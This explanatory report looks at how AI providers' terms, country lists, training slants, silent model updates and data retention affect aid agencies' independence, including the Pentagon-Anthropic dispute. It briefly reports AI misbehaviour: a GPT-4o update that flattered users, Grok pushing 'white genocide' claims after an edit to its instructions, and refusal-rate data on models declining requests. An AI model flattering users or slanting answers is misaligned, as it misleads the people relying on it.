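Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors how people use the company's models. If it suspects that a user may have violated its usage policy, it can warn the user, slow or limit the service, or suspend or end access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard contract for organisations, set a somewhat higher bar by requiring the company to "reasonably" believe that a violation is taking place before it suspends a customer. Anthropic may also suspend a customer if one of its own suppliers cuts it off, or if serving that customer becomes illegal or materially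 more expensive.

Anthropic can suspend a customer's access when the customer "or any User" breaks the rules, so an agency with a public chatbot for refugees could lose the chatbot because of what a single visitor does. Anthropic would have good reason to block only that visitor, but the contract doesn't require it to.

Anthropic's usage policy provides no appeal, although its help pages offer a form for contesting a disabled account. Under the commercial terms, the two sides must first spend 45 days trying to settle a dispute informally. After that, either can take it to a single arbitrator, who sits in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, and in San Francisco for everyone else. A customer that can afford the lawyers may also ask a court for an urgent order. None of these options would help a translation team that can stop work for only a day.

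Staff with personal accounts have less protection. Access Now's *Buyer beware* describes individual aid workers' use of language models for daily tasks as one of the main ways AI enters the sector. Anthropic's consumer terms let the company suspend an account "at our sole discretion for any reason", according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents. ConductAtlas has captured five versions of Anthropic's usage policy, the latest of which took effect on 12 November 2026.

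Anthropic can change its commercial terms and prices with thirty days' notice, which is too short for an agency to move the payroll in the earlier example. Changes that follow from new law take effect immediately.

New wording can cause problems even when the provider intends no change. When Anthropic rewrote its rules on law enforcement in 2025, it dropped a set of exceptions for office tools and data analysis. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* said the rewrite did not change what was allowed, but a police department that had relied on a written exception now had to rely on that explanation instead.

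### Terms that arrive with other software

Many agencies accept these rules without dealing with a model provider. Knack, which sells tools for building databases, attaches other companies' policies to its AI features. Its AI support feature comes with nine documents from Intercom, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. A small charity that uses this feature to get help with its database has to comply with all nine.

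These duties can also change without the charity or its vendor signing anything new. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* quotes three software contracts that bind the customer to "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms, so the customer's obligations change when Anthropic posts an update.

Large buyers can get their own terms. Carahsoft, which resells software to the US government, publishes an adapted version of Anthropic's contract under which federal bodies need to follow only federal law when handling data. Anthropic's usage policy also lets the company adjust its restrictions for "certain governmental customers" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. An aid agency could ask for a similar adjustment, but the policy doesn't provide for one.

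### Where staff may use a model

Each provider publishes a list of countries where people may use its products. The table compares lists from spring and early summer 2026. For OpenAI and Google, it shows access to the API, the connection through which other software uses a model.

| Country or territory | Claude | OpenAI's API | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | no | yes | no |
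| Democratic Republic of the Congo | no | yes | yes |
| Iran | no | no | no |
| Myanmar | no | yes | no |
| Palestine | yes | yes | yes |
| Somalia | no | yes | yes |
| Sudan | no | yes | yes |
| Syria | no | no | no |
| Ukraine | yes | yes, with exceptions | yes |
| Yemen | no | yes | yes |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American and subject to the same sanctions and export laws, so those laws can't fully explain why their lists of supported countries differ. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* leaves out Sudan, Yemen and Somalia, while OpenAI and Google serve all three countries. Anthropic may be more cautious about legal risk or see little business there, but it gives no reasons in its list. Google also suggests that people in unlisted places try Gemini through its cloud service, so its list doesn't cover every way to access Gemini.

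The lists restrict access by users' location, whatever they are working on. Anthropic's interview with Mercy Corps describes a market analysis for the charity's Sudan research that took a day and a half with Claude instead of about a week. An analyst in Nairobi may use Claude for such work, but a colleague in Port Sudan may not. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* explains that users of the Claude app must be physically in a listed place and have a phone number from one. A virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be elsewhere, might get around the block, but using one would still breach the contract. The usage policy also forbids customers from giving access to end users in unlisted countries, so an agency in Geneva may not build a Claude chatbot for displaced people in Darfur.

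If local staff can't use the tool, analysis will probably move to foreign offices, even though the sector says it wants to give local organisations more control. But the Sudanese and Yemeni teams described earlier can still use the other two providers.

The rule that ended Chinese-owned firms' access to Claude in September 2025 could reach further than intended. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains it as a response to governments that can force companies to share data, but the rule also applies to other organisations. On a strict reading, a Sudanese charity's office in Kenya could lose access. Other providers appear to be less strict about ownership. *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries* (Combs, 2026) covers a report that Google and OpenAI sell to "blacklisted" companies.

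### Syria after sanctions

Access can come long after the law starts to change. In May 2025 the US Treasury issued General License 25, which allowed American companies to offer services that had never officially been available in Syria. Before then, according to EFF, an American digital rights group, Syrian developers couldn't use Google Cloud, and people couldn't easily download secure versions of Signal or WhatsApp from Google's app store.

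Many Syrians regained access to the app store in January 2026. The communications minister said that each Google service needed its own approvals, technical changes and testing (Daily Sabah, *Google services start resuming in Syria after years-long ban*). On 24 August the United States removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism (Baker McKenzie, *US Rescinds Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation*). On 9 September the ministry announced that Gemini worked without a VPN, according to a state news agency report (Deeb, 2026, *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN*).

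Gemini arrived more than fifteen months after the licence but only sixteen days after the terrorism designation ended. The delay after the licence suggests over-compliance, but the timing of the launch suggests that Google was waiting for the last legal obstacle to be removed. Peter Micek of Access Now had warned in January 2025 that technology companies "remain wary of the long arm of U.S. law" even after legal restrictions end. *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a post on OpenAI's forum, pointed out that the American trade embargo had ended in December 2025, but Syria was still missing from OpenAI's list in about May 2026.

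Evidence about aid workers is much thinner. In a post titled *Syrian Arab Republic is no longer subject to sanctions*, a person who claimed to work for the UN's disengagement mission in Syria complained that the search engine Kagi still blocked them. The complaint is unverified and concerns peacekeepers, not aid workers. ODI, a British think tank, found more broadly that sanctions still hamper humanitarian operations, including through limits on trade. Neither source documents an AI company's country list stopping an aid programme.

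### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Aid agencies usually have to accept a provider's conditions, but the US Department of Defense refused Anthropic's. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the military's classified networks. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the software for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

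The Pentagon said it didn't intend to do either thing. The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. Anthropic argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. Under a contract for all lawful purposes, Congress and the courts would decide whether that was acceptable, while Anthropic's limits would give the company a say too.

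On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The formal letter followed in early March. The government uses this label for suppliers that might sabotage its systems or let someone else do so. Anthropic was the first American company to receive it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

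The Pentagon had made its designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Its majority found that Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses was a reasonable ground for the designation and that the Pentagon had not retaliated (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer.

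The law at issue in California defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", a term that fits a San Francisco company poorly, while the law before the appeals court covers "any person".

### Is a provider that can influence its model a risk?

The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A rifle manufacturer loses control of a rifle when it delivers it, but an AI company decides during training what a model will refuse to do and can change that with each new version. If the company objects to some military uses, it has a motive and the means to make the model fail at them, and commanders might not discover this until an operation was under way. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, cited Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

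Anthropic said in court filings that it could not switch off or alter a model running on the military's classified networks, and that new versions would reach those networks only with the government's approval. If so, the Pentagon could test each version before installing it, though testing can miss refusals that occur only in rare circumstances.

A broader objection is that the argument applies to every provider. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models and decide what those models refuse, and the Pentagon now buys from them. Anthropic differed in openly stating two limits. Buyers can plan around a supplier's limits more easily when it announces them, and punishing the announcement gives other suppliers a reason to say less. This objection also makes the California court's finding of retaliation more plausible.

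The court's reasoning is a good case for keeping a second model ready, or for dropping Anthropic altogether. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The reasoning is a weaker case for the designation, because the Pentagon could have bought from another company, as it has since largely done. Chatham House also mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as a potential saboteur.

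Michael also said that the military's rules can't be "in the hands of one private company" (quoted in Toh and Mullins). An aid agency could make the same complaint about its own rules. Ukraine's government has a similar worry, and an official said in July 2026 that it would favour AI systems it could run on its own servers, so that providers couldn't restrict them or switch them off (Marchandon and Lo Nostro (2026), in *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*).

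### How Washington uses its buying power

According to Chatham House, a national security directive on 5 June 2026 required US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. This extended the Pentagon's position to other parts of the government. A company that keeps such limits for federal customers will therefore lose those customers. Toh and Mullins write that the Pentagon's deals with other AI firms appear to give it more control over how it uses their models.

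The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for many federal agencies, had proposed similar wording in March. Under its draft clause, suppliers would license their AI for any lawful government purpose, and the systems could not refuse a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Such a clause would govern how the model behaves as well as how it is licensed, since a model learns in training what to refuse.

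In an earlier order, from July 2025, President Trump directed agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI" principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not favour what the order calls dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor pays for removing the system. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts by March 2026 and to collect documents from vendors about how their models work.

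Few people would object to accurate answers, but the second principle is vague, since somebody has to decide when a sentence about racism or gender becomes ideology. The same government's rules for aid grants similarly ban the promotion of "discriminatory equity ideology". A charity with an American grant could therefore face one version of the policy in its grant conditions and, if its provider trains one model for everybody, another in the model's answers.

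So far only the grant rules bind charities directly. The order on AI applies to what federal agencies buy, and companies can still sell different models to others. Vincent describes versions of commercial models tuned for government users, so companies can meet official demands without changing everyone's model. But maintaining two versions costs money, and a provider might find it simpler to train a single model that satisfies its largest customer.

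### China's content rules

China regulates the models the public uses as well as those the state uses. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or harms national unity. Providers of influential services must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch.

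A technical standard of February 2024 set numerical thresholds for this. A provider must test its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. The 5% limit discourages companies from making a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

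China's rules are more detailed than the American principles and much harder to avoid. A company in the United States can give up federal sales and publish a model that breaks both principles, but a company in China can't legally offer the public a model that fails the tests. The Chinese rules don't apply to services offered only to people abroad, so an agency in Nairobi using a Chinese model has no duty to follow them, though they may still have shaped the model's answers.

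### Compared with aid clauses

| | Counter-terrorism clause in a grant | AI provider's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | bans indirect support and links with people "associated with" terrorism | bans support for people "associated with" terrorism or hateful behaviour |
| Penalty | loss of the grant, and possible legal action | loss of the account |
| Flow-down | to partners, contractors and subcontractors | to users, and from software vendors to their customers |
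| Screening | agency checks partners and suppliers against lists | provider may verify the customer's identity and use |
| Appeal | talks with the donor, sometimes a court | a form, or arbitration after 45 days |

The similar wording and the flow-down appear in the contracts, but the effects of the AI terms are a prediction. Aid workers have described in surveys and interviews how grant clauses kept them out of districts. No comparable study covers AI terms, and nobody has publicly reported that a provider suspended an aid agency for dealing with an armed group.

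AI terms will probably cause less over-compliance than grant clauses, because the penalty is smaller. The charity's lawyer in the earlier example feared losing $40 million in grants. If the charity lost its Claude account, it would lose only the time needed to move to another model, which might be a day for translation. That loss is too small to justify abandoning a clinic. The risk of over-compliance grows as an agency builds more of its work around one provider, because a suspension would then stop its payroll and block access to its case files at the same time.

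Screening could become the most serious similarity. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to give access to people under US sanctions. An agency that runs a public chatbot in a district controlled by a listed group doesn't know who is typing. To comply strictly, it would have to ask users for their names and check them, which agencies have refused to do to the people they help. American humanitarian licences might cover the chatbot, but the clause doesn't mention them. No provider is known to have demanded such checks, and agencies would do well to ask for a written exception before one does.

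Jointly refusing conditions worked against some donors, but it would put less pressure on an AI company, because losing the whole humanitarian sector's business would barely affect it.

### Limits that protect the public

Some provider limits protect people who have no other defence against the customer. An asylum seeker has no contract with Anthropic and may not know that an office uses Claude, yet the usage policy entitles that person to a human reviewer. Anthropic's surveillance ban would be an obstacle to a ministry that wanted to use Claude for facial recognition on protesters. Microsoft imposed the same kind of limit when it cut off the Israeli military unit. An institution that could ignore every condition would be more independent, but the people it has power over might be worse off.

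The objection is that nobody elected these companies, yet they write the rules, interpret them and can withdraw them. A government that wants a forbidden use can also look for another supplier. In 2018 Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse battlefield intelligence, after thousands of employees protested. Toh and Mullins recount that the data company Palantir quickly took over the contract. One company's limit may therefore only delay a harmful use, and laws that bind every supplier would work better. Until legislatures pass such laws, the companies' limits are sometimes the only ones.

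The conditions have different triggers. The duty to review asylum recommendations depends on what the customer does to other people, and an agency can comply without giving up any legitimate work. The country list depends on where the customer's staff are, so a nurse in Port Sudan can do nothing to satisfy it. The ban on material support has a protective purpose, but its wording could also cover the negotiations that get a clinic opened. Defining material support and adding a humanitarian exception would remove most of that problem, and American sanctions licences already contain examples of both.

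Government pressure could weaken the protective limits first. The June directive targets companies that restrict what the government may do, including through bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It does not address the country lists or the terms that apply to a charity through its database software.

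## How a provider can shape and observe the work

An agency's contract with a provider doesn't describe how the model will summarise a siege or whose account will come first. The provider largely determines this in training and can change it later. If the provider hosts the model, it also receives everything staff type into it. All this happens while the service runs normally, so an agency may never notice.

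### How a model acquires a slant

Companies build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, the company uses examples and ratings to teach it to follow instructions, answer in a certain tone and refuse some requests. In *Who writes the code?*, Scurrell and Mirković fear that foreign AI companies could impose their values much as donors have. Researchers have looked for such effects in both stages.

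Governments can influence pretraining by publishing large amounts of free text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese-language part of an open training collection for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. After they gave a small open model extra pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles, it answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time.

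AI companies rarely publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues could test commercial models only from the outside. They asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English, translated each pair of answers into one language, and had nine research assistants choose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time.

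The researchers also tested American models in the languages of 37 countries, each home to more than 70% of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Messing, a co-author, repeated the comparison with current models and 38 countries, and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. A correlation can't prove that state media caused the difference, but the pretraining experiment makes it plausible. If so, an aid worker who asks in Tajik about the government may get a more favourable answer than her manager gets from the same model in English.

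Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, blame post-training instead. They tested seven small open-weight models, each available in versions from before and after post-training, on short stories about two countries in conflict. In one story, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The models had to choose which side had acted more justifiably, and the researchers swapped the countries' names to cancel out the effect of their order.

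Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral on China. Post-training moved six of the seven towards the side of the company that made them. The three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The other Chinese models ended up close to neutral or somewhat against China, so the pattern depends heavily on Qwen. Seven coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as six to one about one time in eight.

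The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. A model can absorb a government's phrases in pretraining and learn in post-training which side to take when forced to choose.

### Does a model take its maker's side?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) found that models from different regions gave different moral assessments, and concluded that models appear to share their makers' worldview. A larger test, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), makes that conclusion look too simple. It gave 12 American and 12 Chinese models requests from people who wanted to gain power or reduce someone else's, and varied the nationalities of the person asking and the person who would lose out.

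Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help take power from Americans and their allies than from the Chinese side. However, reversing the two sides changed the refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, while average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models. An agency is therefore much more likely to notice that its model refuses often than that it favours a country.

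Chinese politics is an exception. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* tested nine models from 2023 and 2025 on 145 questions about the subject, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that China's content rules caused it, although the study could not prove this.

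The Chinese models also gave more answers that were completely wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. The Austrian Red Cross unit that researches asylum seekers' countries of origin would notice a refusal at once and could look elsewhere, but it might not catch a false biography of a less famous dissident.

A model may also make political judgements during a task unrelated to politics. Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour". Across 15,680 responses, the models rarely refused and often picked a language themselves. Requests in Hebrew tended to produce Arabic, and requests in Ukrainian or Georgian tended to produce Russian. GPT-5 and Claude asked for clarification most often.

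No agency would send such an odd request, and the choice may reflect common word patterns rather than a political position. But people who complain to aid agencies write about "the enemy" or "those people". A human interpreter can ask whom they mean, while a model may choose a meaning without telling anyone.

The slant most likely to affect aid work probably comes from how models recognise people's needs and has little to do with geopolitics. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* (Vinck and Pham, 2026) reports that language models do reasonably well at recognising needs that people state directly, such as hunger or shelter. They do less well when fear, stigma or culture shapes what people say, as it often does with discrimination and threats to their safety. The paper gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how serious this is. But a needs report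 that relies on such a model could overstate the demand for food and miss evidence of abuse, without anyone at the provider intending it. *How AI learns and what it misses* (Haas, 2025) traces such blind spots to training data that was not collected with humanitarian work in mind.

### What slanted help does to a writer

Experiments suggest that many writers don't notice and correct a slanted draft. In a study described in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write in agreement with that side as people without an assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

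*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's. They didn't notice the change, and explaining the bias to them before or after the task did not reduce the shift (Neuroscience News, *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*).

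Warnings worked better in another setting. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT argued openly for economists' usual view on a policy. ChatGPT persuaded people less when the researchers had told them it was biased against their party. People may resist an argument they recognise as one, but accept a suggested ending to their own sentence. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found, in an experiment with 2,004 people, that just reading a summary above or among their search results also moved people towards its position.

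These experiments probably overstate the effect in an ordinary office, because the researchers made the assistants and summaries favor one side. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that most commercial autocomplete tools claim to avoid overtly political content, though any assistant still has to include some arguments and examples and leave out others. The participants also weren't aid workers writing about places they knew. Someone who has worked in Darfur for ten years should be harder to sway than a new colleague writing to a deadline.

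Even a small slant could matter if many agencies share it. When five agencies separately report the same priorities in a district, coordinators reasonably take the agreement as confirmation. But if all five drafted their reports with the same model, the model may have caused some of the agreement.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI help can also change how readers see the writer. An agency that needs an armed group's trust should therefore be careful about using AI to draft letters to the group's commanders.

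### The same name, a different model

An agency that tests a hosted model and finds it satisfactory can't assume that the model will stay the same. The provider can replace or adjust it while the contract, the screen and the invoice look unchanged. *Humanitarian Procurement Was Built to Buy Trucks, Not AI Software* (Vota, 2026) contrasts this with a water tank, which is the same tank the day after the purchase. It gives the example of aprendIA, a chatbot for teachers that the International Rescue Committee built on OpenAI's models, where the committee doesn't decide when those models change.

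In the best-known measurement of how a model changes after an update, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of guessing. The June version also answered only 22% of opinion questions, down from 98%. But GPT-4 improved at some other tasks, and GPT-3.5 got better at identifying primes, so a customer could not have predicted which tasks would get worse.

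Programmers can often protect themselves by pinning a version, which means requesting a particular version of a model by its dated name. A general name such as "gpt-4" points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. A pinned version lasts only until the provider retires it, and pinning doesn't freeze the instructions, filters and servers around the model, as several incidents show. Pinning is also usually unavailable in chat apps and in AI features inside other software, where many aid workers use models.

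| Incident | What changed | Would pinning have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March to June 2023 | the version behind the general name | yes, while OpenAI still offered the old one |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | an update made it flatter users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days | no, app users could not pin |
| Grok, May 2025 | someone at xAI edited the chatbot's standing instructions | no |
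| Claude, August and September 2025 | server faults, which in the worst hour affected 16% of requests to one model | no |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | a new filter sent some harmless requests to an older model | no |

Grok is the clearest example of a change to a model's political behaviour. After an edit to its instructions, which xAI said was unauthorised, it raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. Training a slant into a model takes work, but one employee could alter Grok's political behaviour by rewriting a few lines of text. Users noticed because the result was absurd, and they might have missed a subtler edit.

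*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework for aid organisations, advises agencies to reassess a system's risks whenever its model changes. An agency's own tests may be the only way for it to find out about a change. It can keep a fixed set of real examples with correct answers and test the system on them every month.

The set has to be fairly large. If a translator's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, a hundred examples would show about five errors before the change and ten after it, which could easily be chance. Five hundred examples would show about 25 and 50, which is unlikely to be chance. Intelehealth, a health organisation where Vota works, avoided the problem by running open models itself, so they change only when it changes them.

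### What the provider can see

Encryption protects text on its way to the provider and in storage. But Vinck and Pham explain that a model has to work on readable data, so sensitive information may be exposed while the model processes it.

Providers keep some of the text they process. Under their 2025 policies, OpenAI and Anthropic normally deleted requests from business customers' software within 30 days, unless the law required them to keep the text or they suspected abuse. Anthropic could keep an exchange that its safety systems had flagged for up to two years, and the safety score for up to seven. Authorised staff could read flagged exchanges, and OpenAI also used outside contractors to review them. OpenAI said it might inform the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

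These exceptions could matter a great deal to an aid agency. Notes about checkpoints, weapons and killings are much more likely to set off a safety filter than budgets are, so the provider may keep the agency's most sensitive text the longest and show it to the most people.

Staff with personal accounts had weaker protection. From autumn 2025, unless they opted out, Anthropic trained on their conversations and kept them for up to five years. Vota notes that local organisations almost never have the paid plans with the strongest privacy guarantees, so the groups closest to displaced people often use the least protected accounts.

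A court can also override a provider's promise to delete. In 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the newspaper might need it as evidence. The order covered free and ordinary paid accounts and most use through OpenAI's API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI stores no requests.

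OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users, but a district judge upheld it. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved. These included any chat that an aid worker deleted in June 2025, even though the aid worker had no part in the lawsuit. In November Wang also ordered the company to give the news organisations 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

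Governments can also obtain an institution's data through its provider. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 obliges American providers to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Congress passed it after Microsoft fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant to read the content of messages, and a court can forbid the provider from telling the customer. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent. Renting a model in a Frankfurt data centre therefore doesn't remove the risk if an American company controls the data. Another US law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, allowed intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual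 warrants.

### Displaced people and armed groups

An army can use a list of displaced people to find out where its opponents' relatives live. Removing the names before uploading the list isn't always enough to prevent harm. Vinck and Pham warn that someone can re-identify people by combining anonymised data with other records, or use the data to draw harmful conclusions about a whole community. Fifty anonymous complaints from one village, for example, may reveal which ethnic group lives there. The people who complained often had little choice about giving their details, because they needed to register for aid, and they could not have foreseen that a foreign company would process the information.

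Every copy of the data also gives thieves another target. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, many of them separated from their families by war.

Talks with armed groups carry a legal danger too. If the charity with the rural clinics uses a hosted model to summarise its meetings with the group that controls the district, the summaries may record what the charity paid at the checkpoint and whom it consulted about the permit. An American prosecutor who suspected material support could seek a warrant for them, and the charity might not find out until much later. The group's commander can't inspect the provider's records either. If he believes the Americans can read what he says, he may stop talking, even if nobody ever asks for the summaries.

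There is no public case of a government obtaining an aid agency's conversations with an AI model. Many agencies already keep their email with Microsoft or Google, where the same American laws apply, but AI increases the amount of material a government could obtain, because staff now type in interview notes and half-formed judgements that used to stay in a notebook. UN agencies have some protection, since a 1946 convention makes the UN's documents inviolable wherever they are. Ordinary charities have nothing comparable, so they would be wise to keep lists of people and interview notes off hosted models.

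### Is this more than a consultant's influence?

If all influence counted as a loss of independence, no organisation would ever have been independent, because every tool influences the work people do with it. For example, a registration form with one box for the head of the household affects which women receive aid. A consultant also brings opinions to the work, keeps notes and can be subpoenaed.

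The agency's independence depends on whether it can notice the influence and overrule it. When a manager who knows the district corrects a model's draft summary, the model has no more influence than a junior colleague. But the staff who can't read Arabic act on whatever the translator gives them. Paying an Arabic speaker to check a sample each week would restore much of their control without any change by the provider.

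Unlike a consultant, a provider can alter the advice to thousands of organisations in one afternoon, and those organisations have no author to question about it. Most of the slants researchers have measured look accidental. But operational independence depends on what an outsider can do, and the Grok incident shows that a provider's staff can redirect a model's answers overnight.

Reading an agency's notes doesn't stop or redirect its work, but the agency loses independence when someone uses the notes against it, or when staff and armed groups change what they say because they expect this to happen.

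In March 2026 the CDAC Network, an alliance concerned with trustworthy information in crises, published a briefing on this problem, *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve write that "when data flows are governed elsewhere, independence narrows." They also describe "responsibility without control", in which an agency must answer for systems it can't fully inspect. They argue that even the most capable humanitarian organisation can't verify its own claims about an AI system if the vendor hides how it works. They want outside bodies to check humanitarian AI, much as inspectors certify aircraft.

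The diagnosis is sound, although the team behind the briefing also has a remedy to promote. *SAFE AI*, the framework the team published in May with two co-authors, defines independence much as the UN does. In practice, it would have agencies keep the authority to pause, modify or shut down an AI system. An agency can pause or shut down its use of any hosted model if it can work without that model. It usually can't modify the model beyond changing its own instructions and settings. An agency also has no reason to pause a model if it hasn't noticed the slant, so outside checks would help most with detecting it.

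Outside checks could also create a new dependence. Britain's foreign ministry paid for the framework, which is intended to become a standard that donors expect. An agency that adopted the framework to rely less on its model provider's word might then have to meet it to keep its grants. The framework asks for only a day or two of work on low-risk uses, but donors could ask for more, which would be hardest for local groups with no AI specialist.

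## Why changing provider is slow and costly

An agency that dislikes its provider's rules, or notices a slant in the model's answers, can move its work to another company. The leaving-time test gives a single figure for how long the move takes. The earlier example used 14 days for moving complaint translation when no second model had been tested. Pasting a translation prompt into a different chatbot takes a minute, so most of those days must go on something else.

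### Where the days go

Moving one AI task can involve seven jobs.

| Part of the move | What staff have to do | Can they do it before a cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | adapt the instructions and examples to the new model | yes |
| Tool connections and agents | reconnect the model to email, files and databases, and rebuild agents that use them | yes |
| Security approval | check the new company's contract, data handling and country list | yes |
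| Data and stored embeddings | export files and saved conversations, and index documents again | mostly, but new material keeps arriving |
| Retesting | run real examples through the new model and check the answers | yes, until the model changes |
| Staff habits | learn where the new model tends to go wrong | only by using it |
| Lost skills | do the task by hand in the meantime | by practising |

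Staff can do some of these jobs at the same time, so the leaving time is usually shorter than their total. In the translation example, suppose that adapting the prompt takes one day and connecting the new model to the complaints inbox takes three. Meanwhile a data protection officer spends ten days approving the new company, because the complaints contain personal details. Staff can't test the model on real complaints until the officer has finished, and testing takes four days. The leaving time is therefore

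max(10, 1 + 3) + 4 = 14 days.

Even if an AI coding assistant did the adapting and connecting in an afternoon, this move would take just as many days. It would take eight days if the officer had approved the second company in advance.

Stored data causes a less obvious delay. Many AI tools search an agency's own documents before they answer. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A tool can't compare embeddings from two different models, so an agency that loses its embedding model has to process the whole archive again with a new one. The computing is cheap. In 2024 OpenAI charged $0.02 per million tokens, or word fragments, for its smaller embedding model, so 50,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each would have cost $2. The work mostly falls to staff, who have to find the original files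 and check that the search still turns up the right documents.

An assistant's memory of past conversations is harder to move. *MIGRO* (2026) describes a memory system that a new model can take over without reprocessing the whole history. The system gave better answers than the alternatives its developers tested. The developers had to do more than match the length of the embeddings, because models split words into different fragments.

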